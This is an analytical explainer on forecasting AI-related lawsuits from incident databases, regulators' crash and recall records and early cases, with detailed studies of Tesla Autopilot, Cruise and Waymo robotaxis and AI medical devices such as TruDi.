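# Forecasting AI Litigation from Incident Databases, Recalls and Early Lawsuits

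## What is being forecast, and from which records

Forecasting AI litigation means predicting which harms from artificial intelligence will lead to lawsuits, how many suits there will be, and who will bring them. Insurers, company lawyers and regulators can all use such predictions. Because there is no long record of past cases, forecasters rely on public databases of AI failures, regulators' records of crashes, injuries and recalls, and the earliest lawsuits. They assume that when reports of a harm accumulate, lawsuits over it will follow.

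A typical forecast is that some type of claim will "dominate" AI litigation. That could mean the most suits, the most people suing, or the most money at stake, and in 2026 a different kind of case ranks first on each measure.

### Filings, claimants and money

Copyright leads AI litigation in number of filings, though by how much is unclear. *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026), a release from J.S. Held, a consulting firm that tracks AI disputes, puts copyright and other creators' claims at more than half of all AI litigation. That is hard to reconcile with the firm's own numbers. When J.S. Held introduced its tracker, it counted roughly 350 cases and wrote that about 69% of AI suits did not involve intellectual property. Only 73 more cases were filed in the first half of 2026, so even if all of them had been copyright suits, the share would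 have reached about 43%. The firm has probably changed its categories. Copyright is still a good candidate for the largest single group. *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026), a running chart from the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, showed the number 138 on 29 August, apparently its count of suits.

The number of filings also depends on whether lawyers bring a grievance as one complaint or several. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate complaints, which add eight to a count of filings. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated, share counsel and use long identical passages.

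In hiring, by contrast, one filing can cover thousands of people. *Mobley v. Workday* is a case against a company that sells recruitment software. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the case's age-discrimination collective, a group suit that each member must opt into. Workday told the court that the further classes the plaintiffs want would "sweep in millions of applicants". The company has a reason to stress that figure, since an unmanageable class is an argument against certifying one. Even so, hiring has the strongest case for ranking first by number of people involved.

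Among AI lawsuits, those brought by investors allege the largest losses. *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (Randall, 2026) reported that shareholders filed 15 AI-related class actions in the first half of the year. These were 13% of the main filings but accounted for $385 billion of the $529 billion in alleged losses. The losses are falls in companies' market value, and defendants usually end up paying only a small fraction of them. By contrast, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in its 2025 settlement with book authors. The type of AI lawsuit with the largest alleged losses may therefore not be the type that leads to the largest payments.

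Even the choice of cases can change the ranking. Press Council of South Africa's *Beyond regulation* describes a set of 500 AI cases, of which the largest group, 92, concerns the legal profession. Another 56 concern intellectual property and 49 the use of AI by public administrations. A forecast that one type of claim will dominate is testable only if it specifies both the measure and the list of cases.

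### The incident databases

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused harm or nearly did, though each database words this differently. The longest-running collection is the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Its founder, Sean McGregor, began the work in late 2018 and modelled it on the aviation industry, which archives its accidents to avoid repeating them. He hoped that companies and governments would share their own records, but they mostly have not. One reason, according to *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), is that a plaintiff's lawyer can demand a company's written account of a harm in court.

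Volunteers collect the material, which is mainly news, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) reports 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors come across an article and pass it on, while some run keyword alerts. Human editors then decide which submissions to record as incidents.

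AIID held 1,460 incidents that spring. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 148 new entries from May through July, which brought the highest incident number to 1618. By mid-November it had reached 1828. Incident numbers are only a proxy for the count, but the total is probably around 1,800. The pace has risen, from 148 new entries in three months to about 210 new numbers in the next three and a half. Atherton warns against taking a rise like this as evidence of more harm. One cluster in the summer batch exists because the editor searched back through Kosovo's local press.

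The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses far less human labour. Language models sort clusters of news articles from a commercial news service into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. In spring 2026 AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. At the start of December it showed only a combined total of about 19,533, roughly a third more. About 600 of those entries had been added since about 10 November, when the total was 18,935.

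Part of that bulk comes from AIM's method, which groups articles only if they appear within four days of one another, so a story that returns to the news a month later can become a second incident. The entries dated 1 December include a former OpenAI researcher's warning of a collapse in asset prices and a plan to put a data centre into orbit. They also include two new lawsuits, one by parents against Google over its Gemini chatbot in schools and one by New Mexico against Elon Musk's company xAI. An entry that consists of a lawsuit can't help forecast that lawsuit, and because AIM's totals include such entries, comparing them with court filings partly compares the filings with themselves.

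A third database, AIAAIC, is also open to the public and has no ties to a government or company, according to Longterm Wiki's *AIAAIC Repository*. Its initials stand for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". Charlie Pownall, a communications adviser, started it in 2019, and volunteers help maintain it from public reports. Because it includes controversies, an entry need not involve an injury.

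### Regulators' files and litigation trackers

Regulators' records depend much less on what journalists find interesting, because the law requires reporting. In the United States, carmakers and operators of driverless vehicles must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration under a 2021 order. Medical device manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries involving devices to the Food and Drug Administration, which says it receives more than two million reports a year on devices of every kind. Both agencies also publish recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a faulty product. For software, the correction can be an update that the owner barely notices.

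Mengesha and colleagues place vehicle crash filings in their strongest class of evidence, sources from which an analyst can read a figure directly. But no American regulator keeps a similar open file for chatbots, hiring software or the copying of books.

Litigation trackers start from court cases. Law students and Professor Robert Brauneis maintain George Washington University's *Database of AI Litigation* (DAIL), adding cases as they learn of them, and readers can suggest others. Its subjects range from hiring algorithms and criminal sentencing to accidents with autonomous vehicles. It excludes suits over AI patents but includes some data-protection cases that may not involve AI. The university's description doesn't give the total number of cases. DAIL's most useful feature for forecasting is that it includes cases from the complaint stage. In GW Today's *A Database from GW Law Informs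 Users on Litigation Relating to AI* (2023), Brauneis explained that researchers who wait for published decisions may be a year or two behind.

J.S. Held's *AI Disputes Monitor* is a commercial product that combines public sources with the firm's own analysis. It covered 468 disputes at the end of September 2026, 115 of them begun since January, according to *AI cases are focusing more on how systems act after deployment* (Carolino, 2026). The firm estimates that 93% of all AI cases were filed in the United States, and about three-fifths of those in California, New York and Illinois. J.S. Held also sells expert testimony for such disputes and benefits when litigation grows, which is a reason to rely more on its counts than on how it characterizes them.

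AIM now has about 42 entries for every dispute in the J.S. Held monitor, and AIID has about four. Because the ratio differs tenfold depending on the database, it cannot provide a fixed rate for converting incident counts into lawsuit counts.

### From harm to lawsuit

Most injuries never become lawsuits, for reasons that have little to do with AI. William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat gave the best-known account of how injuries become disputes in a 1980–81 article, which divided the process into "naming, blaming, claiming". A person names an injury by recognising an experience as one, blames by holding somebody else responsible, and claims by asking that party for a remedy. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat thought the early stages mattered most but were the hardest to study, because unnamed injuries leave no trace.

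AI makes blaming harder. A rejected job applicant sees a polite email and may never learn that a program ranked the application. After blaming come the requirements of the legal system. The injured person has to find a lawyer, the law has to supply a cause of action (a recognised ground for suing, such as negligence or copyright infringement), and the case has to be worth its cost. Written as a product, the chain is:

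lawsuits = *E* × *h* × *P*(notice) × *P*(blame) × *P*(lawyer) × *P*(cause of action) × *P*(sue)

Here *E* is exposure, the amount of use in which the harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held, and *h* is the number of harms per unit of exposure. Each probability is conditional on the person having passed the earlier steps. If all five probabilities were one half, about 3% of harms would reach a court.

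The last probability depends on whether *q* × *D* is greater than *C*, where *q* is the chance of winning, *D* the damages and *C* the cost of the case. Suppose that a biased program costs an applicant $5,000 and that the chance of winning is 40%. The claim is worth $2,000, so no lawyer will spend $200,000 on it. If a thousand such applicants sue as a class, their claim is worth $2 million, which would justify the expense. Statutory damages, which are sums the law fixes per violation without proof of loss, raise *D*. Rules on class actions and damages can therefore create a wave of suits even when the harm is no more common than before.

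Medicine offers the best measurement of how few negligent injuries lead to legal claims. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, researchers reviewed the records of about 30,000 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984 and matched them to the state's malpractice claims. They judged that negligence had injured 280 of these patients, eight of whom filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the state, they estimated that 1.5% of patients injured by negligence filed claims, with a confidence interval of zero to 3.2%.

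The study also found that most of the claims in the sample came from patients in whose records the reviewers had found no negligent injury. A forecast built on harms alone would have missed most of them. The statewide ratio of one claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries therefore overstates how often negligently injured patients made claims. The data are old and concern hospitals, and some of the 280 injuries were too slight to be worth a suit. Forecasts of AI litigation could still go wrong in the same ways, because the causes of harm are often harder to see than in a hospital chart.

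Cases continue to drop out after a person has noticed a harm and blamed someone for it. Richard Miller and Austin Sarat surveyed American households in the same period about grievances worth $1,000 or more. Of every 1,000 grievances, 718 led to a claim, 103 involved a lawyer and 50 led to a court filing. Injury grievances led to 38 filings per 1,000, and discrimination grievances led to eight. Two harms that are equally common and equally resented could therefore differ almost fivefold in court filings.

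The number of recorded incidents is *E* × *h* × *r*, where *r* is the reporting rate, the share of harms that reach a database. Dividing lawsuits by recorded incidents cancels exposure and harm, leaving the product of the five probabilities divided by *r*. A rising incident count predicts rising litigation only while that ratio stays constant. The ratio may well change, because a single famous case can prompt journalists to look for similar events and victims to blame the software. Reports and suits would then rise together with no increase in harm, and a forecast that assumed harm was growing might still predict the rise in suits.

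The formula counts potential claimants, but a class action combines many claimants into one filing. It also doesn't account for suits by state attorneys general, who sue without having been injured themselves, or for investor suits, which follow a fall in the share price. The cause of that fall may be something no incident database would list.

### Checking a record against the courts

A record's value as a warning can be tested on harms that have already led to lawsuits. Five kinds of harm provide enough material: crashes of cars with driver assistance or no driver, failures of medical devices, self-harm linked to chatbots, automated decisions hidden from the people they affect, and copyright and investor losses, taken together. The test for each is to list what the record held before the suits began, measure the lead time between the first clear signal and the first wave of suits, and list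 the misses. Misses are harms that reached court without an entry in the record and entries that led to no suit. A wave means several suits over the same harm, so a lone early case counts as part of the signal.

AIID dates each incident by when the event happened, but its editors may add the entry years later. For example, the allegedly wrongful arrest of Kimberlee Williams, after Maryland police relied on a facial recognition lead, is dated 23 June 2021, but it entered the database in the batch that Atherton described for May to July 2026. A researcher who sorts by event date would wrongly count it as a warning available in 2021. Lead time has to be measured from the day an entry became public, and it is zero or negative when the entry itself is based on a lawsuit.

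## Driver assistance and robotaxis: compulsory crash reports, recalls and verdicts

Crashes involving driving software leave better records than most harms from AI. Companies have reported them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) since June 2021 under its Standing General Order. But the first American families to sue Tesla over deaths in cars running its Autopilot system did so in 2019, two years before the order.

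### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* distinguishes two kinds of system. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Autopilot, steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving within the area and conditions its maker specifies.

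The duty to report falls on companies, not drivers or owners. The order applies to 106 named manufacturers and operators, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order's approval. A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if its system was running at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For robotaxis, a crash that ends in a tow also requires a five-day report, and a minor crash goes into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, if the robotaxi hit another vehicle or object, or if it crashed on its own.

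NHTSA expects about 3,700 reports of Level 2 crashes and 5,400 of driverless crashes a year, although millions of American cars have Level 2 systems and Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, has only about 4,000 vehicles. Robotaxis produce more reports in large part because their reporting threshold is lower and their sensors record almost every contact.

An amended order that took effect on 16 June 2025 changed what the counts measure. NHTSA dropped a one-day deadline for the most serious crashes, stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, and ended most duplicate reports of the same crash. It also added the $1,000 threshold for robotaxis and stopped requiring a report when a Level 2 crash led only to a tow. A fall in reports after June 2025 would therefore partly reflect the new rules. The agency estimates that companies will now spend about 19,200 hours a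 year on reporting, down from 31,300.

The order also makes crash reports harder to compare with lawsuits, because a company must report a crash once it has "notice" of it, and notice can come from a news story, a customer's claim or a lawsuit. A suit can therefore lead to a report that seems to have predicted it. The published files include the date each report was first submitted, so researchers can at least check whether the report or the suit came first.

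NHTSA warns against comparing manufacturers by their number of reports, because some cars send crash data to the manufacturer almost at once, while other manufacturers learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them and mentions that the driver-assistance system was on. If two makers each have 100 reportable crashes, but one learns of 95 and the other of 20, the first will appear to have almost five times as many crashes. In the agency's first release of data, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 reported Level 2 crashes. Tesla's cars transmit unusually detailed data and its drivers use Autopilot a great deal, so that number could not show whether the system was more dangerous than its rivals.

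The other obstacle is that NHTSA does not collect the number of vehicles a company has on the road or the miles they drive. When the agency answered comments on the order in 2026, it declined to add mileage, calling the order an "early-warning mechanism" not meant for comparing technologies. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) questioned how much the public can learn from such heavily redacted records.

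Mengesha and colleagues rank vehicle crash filings highest. This ranking is easier to defend for robotaxis than for driver assistance, because a company may never learn of a crash involving driver assistance.

### Autopilot from the first deaths to the verdict

Joshua Brown died in May 2016 when his Tesla Model S, running on Autopilot, hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway. NHTSA announced an investigation at the end of June, which was the first clear public signal in the United States.

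| Date | Event | Months since June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | NHTSA announces its investigation of Brown's death | 0 |
| January 2017 | NHTSA closes the investigation without finding a defect | 7 |
| March 2018 | Walter Huang dies in California when his Model X hits a highway barrier | 21 |
| Spring 2019 | Huang's family sues Tesla | about 34 |
| August 2019 | The family of Jeremy Banner, who died in Florida that March, sues Tesla | 38 |
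| 2021 | The family of Naibel Benavides Leon sues Tesla | about 58 |
| August 2021 | NHTSA investigates 11 crashes at emergency scenes | 62 |
| December 2023 | Tesla recalls about 2 million cars by software update | 90 |
| August 2025 | A Miami jury finds Tesla partly responsible for Benavides's death | 110 |
| February 2026 | The trial judge upholds the verdict | 116 |

If the Huang and Banner cases count as the first wave, the lead time was about three years. A father in Beijing sued in 2016 over his son's death in China, but that single suit counts as part of the early signal. Only the 2016 investigation entered the official record early enough to predict the wave. NHTSA began its second investigation 28 months after Huang's family sued and published its first crash reports after 38 months, and the recall came after 56 months. The early signal was easy to misread, since a forecaster who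 checked in 2017 would have found that the first investigation had closed without finding a defect.

NHTSA's records gave more warning of later suits. The 2021 investigation concerned Teslas that had hit stationary emergency vehicles. Eighteen months after it opened, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in the same kind of crash. His Model S was on Autopilot at about 70 mph when it hit a fire engine parked across a California interstate at around 4 a.m., according to Lambert (2026), *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*. Judging by its case number, his family's federal suit dates from 2024, about three years after the investigation opened.

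The law explains part of these delays. California and Florida generally allow two years to file a wrongful-death suit, so deaths in one year lead to suits over the next two. A count of deaths could therefore help forecast when suits will arrive, but not how many families will sue.

The Benavides case took more than six years from crash to verdict. On 25 April 2019 George McGee drove a Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph, with Autopilot engaged, while he bent to look for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Benavides and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, which supports Tesla's appeal, lists a district-court case number that dates the suit to 2021. Florida's two-year limit for filing makes April of that year the likely deadline,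 before NHTSA's second investigation and well before the recall.

Jurors found Tesla 33% responsible for the fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists awards of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two amounts are Tesla's third of about $129 million in compensatory damages. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the judge refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it.

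Tesla's appeal is pending, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that if the court upholds liability, the three states want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. Based on Tesla's share of that award, the limit would reduce punitive damages to about $128 million. A forecast of the money at stake could be off by more than $70 million depending on whether the court applies the limit.

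Tesla won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023, an injury case in Los Angeles in April and *Molander v. Tesla*, a fatal case that a jury decided in October. Lambert overlooks *Molander* when he argues that Tesla settles fatal cases just before trial and lost badly the one time it didn't. After those two wins, a lawyer estimating the chance of success at the end of 2023 had good reason to turn down an Autopilot case, although NHTSA's crash file was growing. By February 2026, after the Benavides verdict, Electrek wrote of dozens of similar cases in the courts.

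There are thousands of Level 2 crash reports a year but only dozens of pending cases. The comparison is crude, because the reports cover all manufacturers and include crashes in which an airbag opened but nobody was hurt. Still, a reported crash seldom becomes a reported lawsuit. Outsiders also cannot track payouts, since Tesla settled both the Mendoza case and the suit over Johna Story on undisclosed terms. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving, the company's more capable Level 2 system, killed Story, who was 71, on an Arizona highway in 2023.

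The Mendoza case also depended on what Tesla had promised about its cars, which a forecaster would not have found in the crash reports. In May 2025 the judge dismissed the family's claim that Tesla had concealed information, but let them pursue fraudulent misrepresentation. He found the name "Autopilot" plausibly misleading and held that the family could sue over Elon Musk's statement that the system was "probably better" than a human driver. When a commenter raised the marketing of driver assistance, NHTSA replied that it was beyond the scope of the renewal.

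### Cruise and Waymo

The case of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, shows how little warning there may be before litigation. On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two weeks later the company recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responds after a collision. Cruise settled with the woman for between $8 million and $12 million, according to press reports. In December a shareholder sued General Motors over its statements about the technology. All of this followed from a single crash, so there was no lead time to measure.

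Cruise's early reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, the fact most likely to matter in court. The company later paid the agency a $1.5 million penalty and admitted, in a deal with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report.

Waymo has recalled its software more often than Cruise did. Its recall of almost 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 was at least its fifth, after recalls in February 2024, June 2024, May 2025 and December 2025, although WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026) counted it as the fourth in 28 months. The first of these recalls followed minor collisions with a towed pickup truck, the second concerned a utility pole, the third concerned gates and chains, and the fourth was for passing stopped school buses.

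The June recall followed cases of robotaxis driving into closed construction zones on freeways in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). The problem recurred near Burlingame, where three robotaxis entered a closure, and the state barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide and filed two more recalls, one of them for closed lanes. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes. The size of the recall is uncertain, because Hale's title gives 4,488 vehicles and The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives 3,871.

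Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from either the closed-lane problem or the school-bus problem. The Standing General Order would have missed both because its definition of a crash requires a physical impact. NHTSA has declined to ask for near misses, saying they would add to companies' reporting burden. Recalls therefore capture hazards that crash reports leave out. But nobody can sue over an injury from a hazard that has hurt no one, and people do sue Waymo over problems outside its recalls. In June 2025, a cyclist in San Francisco sued after a passenger opened a robotaxi's door into her path, which none of the recalls had concerned.

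### Crashes per mile

Waymo publishes the mileage that NHTSA doesn't collect, which makes it possible to compare a count with a rate. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles. Multiplying the two gives the number of crashes:

271.3 × 0.67 ≈ 182

Waymo reported 220.6 million miles through March 2026 and a rate of 0.71 crashes per million miles, or about 157 crashes. The count rose by 25 in three months, while the rate fell by about 6%.

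At 25 injury crashes a quarter, Waymo would add about 100 a year, and more as its fleet grows, so claims against the company should rise. But its crash rate is lower than the rate it estimates for human drivers on comparable roads, who would have had 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1,020 over the distance Waymo's cars drove. If robotaxis replace human drivers, there should be fewer injury suits over car crashes in total.

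Both forecasts can be right, because they concern different defendants. An insurer that covers Waymo needs the crash count, since people sue over crashes. It can use the crash rate to judge whether claims are likely to grow faster than mileage. The 25 extra crashes occurred over about 51 million extra miles, or roughly 0.5 per million, so on these figures claims should grow more slowly than mileage.

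Few of the 182 crashes are likely to be worth a large lawsuit against Waymo. The company counts crashes regardless of fault, and 88 were front-to-rear collisions, some of which may have been caused by the driver behind. Crashes with serious injuries more often justify the cost of a lawsuit, but they were rare. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 55, which implies about three such crashes in 271 million miles. Three events are too few to support a reliable forecast of major verdicts.

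Waymo produced these figures itself, but it draws them from its NHTSA reports and lets researchers download the list. Its human benchmark includes an adjustment for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6, still almost four times Waymo's rate. The benchmark's exclusion of freeways is a greater limitation here, because Waymo's latest recall problems arose on them. Quartz (2026) also notes analysts' objection that the vehicles drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

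Incomplete mileage data can reverse the result of a crash-rate comparison. When NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation in 2017, it wrote that Tesla's crash rate had fallen by almost 40% after the company introduced automatic steering. Quality Control Systems, a research firm, sued to obtain the data and found that for most of the cars the mileage before the change was missing or incomplete, which inflated the earlier crash rate. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the rate had risen by 59%. Today's public crash file does not include the mileage outsiders would need to calculate a crash rate for Autopilot.

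### Whether a recall predicts lawsuits

Research on recalls has mostly examined whether they prevent accidents or lower share prices, and little of it tracks whether owners' complaints or recalls are followed by lawsuits. Forecasts therefore have to rely on individual cases, which give mixed evidence.

The Autopilot recall came after lawsuits had begun, and 15 months after a consumer class action over Tesla's marketing of its driver assistance. With General Motors' ignition switches, one early suit helped expose the defect, and thousands of claims followed the recall. After Brooke Melton died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in 2010, her parents sued, and an engineer working on their case discovered that the company had changed the switch without altering the part number. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014. It then set up a compensation fund, which received 4,343 claims and accepted 399.

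This is probably because victims differed in what they already knew. Few families could have suspected an ignition switch until GM announced the fault, so the recall made them more likely to blame the company, whereas Autopilot's drivers already knew that the system was on. By the same reasoning, recalls should be more useful for forecasting when a product's failures are hard for victims to detect, as they can be with an implanted medical device.

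A recall's effect on the strength of an individual case also depends on when the crash happened. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a safety measure that a company took after an injury to prove that the product was defective, although a court may admit it for other purposes. The Benavides crash happened more than four years before Tesla's December 2023 recall, and the Mendoza crash ten months before. For later crashes, the rule doesn't exclude evidence of the recall, and a plaintiff can argue that Tesla already knew of the danger.

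A failed remedy could make that argument stronger. NHTSA opened a query into Tesla's recall in April 2024, after further crashes of cars that had received the update. It opened another into Waymo's school-bus recall on 6 November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said its fix was in place. If a Waymo robotaxi hits a child at a school bus, the query will give the family's lawyers an official record that Waymo knew of the problem and that its fix may not have worked.

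An investigation can supply evidence before any recall. Story's death in Arizona prompted both her daughter's suit and the investigation of Full Self-Driving that NHTSA opened in 2024 (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026). In March 2026 the agency moved the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage. It wrote that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system "did not detect common roadway conditions that impaired camera visibility" until immediately before the crash. Tesla settled with Story's daughter within about three months. The terms are secret, so it is unknown whether NHTSA's findings influenced the settlement.

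## Medical devices: adverse-event reports, recalls and lawsuits

A patient under anaesthetic can't tell whether software has shown the surgeon's instruments in the wrong place. Patients and their lawyers could therefore learn more from public records of device failures than drivers learned from Tesla's recall. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps two such records, one of adverse-event reports and one of recalls.

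### What the two files contain

Adverse-event reports go into a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must file reports, and doctors and patients can file voluntarily. A manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. It normally has 30 days, or five if the public needs urgent protection. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that a user's mistake can also make an event reportable.

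An adverse-event report does very little to establish that a device caused harm. The FDA warns in *Problems Reported with Essure*, a page about a contraceptive implant, that reports can be incomplete, unverified or biased, that several may describe one event, and that they can't show how often a problem occurs. Babic and colleagues found two reports on AI devices that were filed as deaths. In both, a spouse had told the maker of a blood glucose monitor that a user had died. One death was unrelated to the monitor, and nothing suggested that the monitor was involved in the other.

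The recall database is firmer evidence, because a record begins when a company decides to correct or remove its own product. Each record gives the company's reason, the number of units and the FDA's view of the cause. The database still leaves out software updates that companies didn't label as recalls.

### Finding the AI in a report

To find reports and recalls that involve AI, researchers usually match product names against a separate FDA list of AI-enabled devices. The FDA made the list by searching regulatory documents for AI-related terms, and calls it incomplete. A match shows only that the product contains AI, not that the AI played a part in the reported problem. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) counted at least 1,401 reports on listed devices between 2021 and October 2025, but only 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned a problem with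 software, algorithms or programming.

Even reading the reports one by one doesn't settle whether the AI was involved. In 2024, Handley, Krevat and colleagues reviewed 429 reports on AI-enabled devices and judged that 108 might involve the AI and that 148 held too little information to tell.

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. A laboratory machine that identifies microbes accounted for 319 of the reports and the glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. They write that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but their own breakdown by product type shows that no four devices could account for more than 82%. Even at the lower figure, a rise in "AI device reports" could come from one company, which might just be more diligent about filing than its competitors.

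The reports also lacked details a lawyer would need. None gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date, compared with 22% for devices in general.

Some AI faults can't appear in MAUDE because they show up only across many patients. Suppose a program gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. The program is badly wrong about the group, but no single result is clearly a malfunction, since a patient with an 80% chance of disease may be healthy. A program that works worse for one ethnic group raises the same difficulty. MAUDE collects reports of individual events, so nobody would have an event to report. A patient who sued over such a program would also struggle to prove that it had caused the error in their case.

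### Recalls of AI devices

The most cited recall study, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It found that 60 devices (6.3%) had 182 recalls between them. The study counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one recall, so one fault could count several times. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls.

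Companies began 43% of these recalls within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared through the same route, known as 510(k). Under 510(k), a maker generally has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without having to test it on patients. Only 3.4% of the devices themselves had a first recall within a year, and an estimated 8.2% within five years. Many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall, which raises the share of recalls that came in the first year.

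AI devices may need recalls less often than other medical devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), which covers clearances up to July 2023, found adverse-event reports for 5.2% of AI devices and recalls for 5.8%. Both rates were lower than for other 510(k) devices.

Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for clearance date, medical specialty and type of manufacturer. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors to launch early may be responsible. Large companies probably also sell more units, which gives users more chances to find a fault. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm"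 the study's numbers.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used different methods and found a weaker link between clinical testing and recalls. It followed 903 devices to August 2024, by which time companies had recalled 43, after a median of 458 days. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. After adjustment for other features, devices whose records didn't say whether there had been a study had 1.39 times the recall risk of those with one. The plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, meaning no difference.

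Ren and colleagues added safety notices from 18 European countries to the MAUDE data, but 22 of the 43 recalled devices still appeared in neither source. Of the 16 devices flagged in both sources, companies had recalled eight. The analysis recorded only whether a problem had ever been reported, and some reports may have followed the recall, so this share may overstate how well reports warn of recalls. Neither Ren's team nor Lee's checked whether the recalled devices led to lawsuits, so their figures can't show how often that happens.

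### TruDi, from reports to lawsuits

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine-learning software to identify parts of the anatomy and plan a path between two points. In the roughly three years before that change, the FDA received eight reports on the device, including one of an injury. Reuters counted at least 100 reports after it, with at least 10 people injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

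Reports rose from about three a year to about 25. Nobody has published the number of operations that used TruDi in each period, so part of the rise could come from wider use.

Two of the injured patients sued. Erin Ralph had a sinus operation in Texas in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough had one in May 2023. According to their suits, each suffered damage to a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain, and then a stroke. Both say TruDi's AI contributed. Acclarent denies this and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use". The same surgeon operated on both women, so their cases alone aren't enough to distinguish a fault in the device from the way he used it.

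The recall came after both operations. On 21 September 2023 Acclarent told customers that one software version could show the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. It warned of possible leaks of cerebrospinal fluid and damage to the base of the skull. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) covers 141 units and lists the cause as "Software Design Change". It doesn't mention AI, so a keyword search for AI recalls would miss it. Ralph's operation used a balloon, and the curette fault doesn't show that TruDi also showed the balloon in the wrong place.

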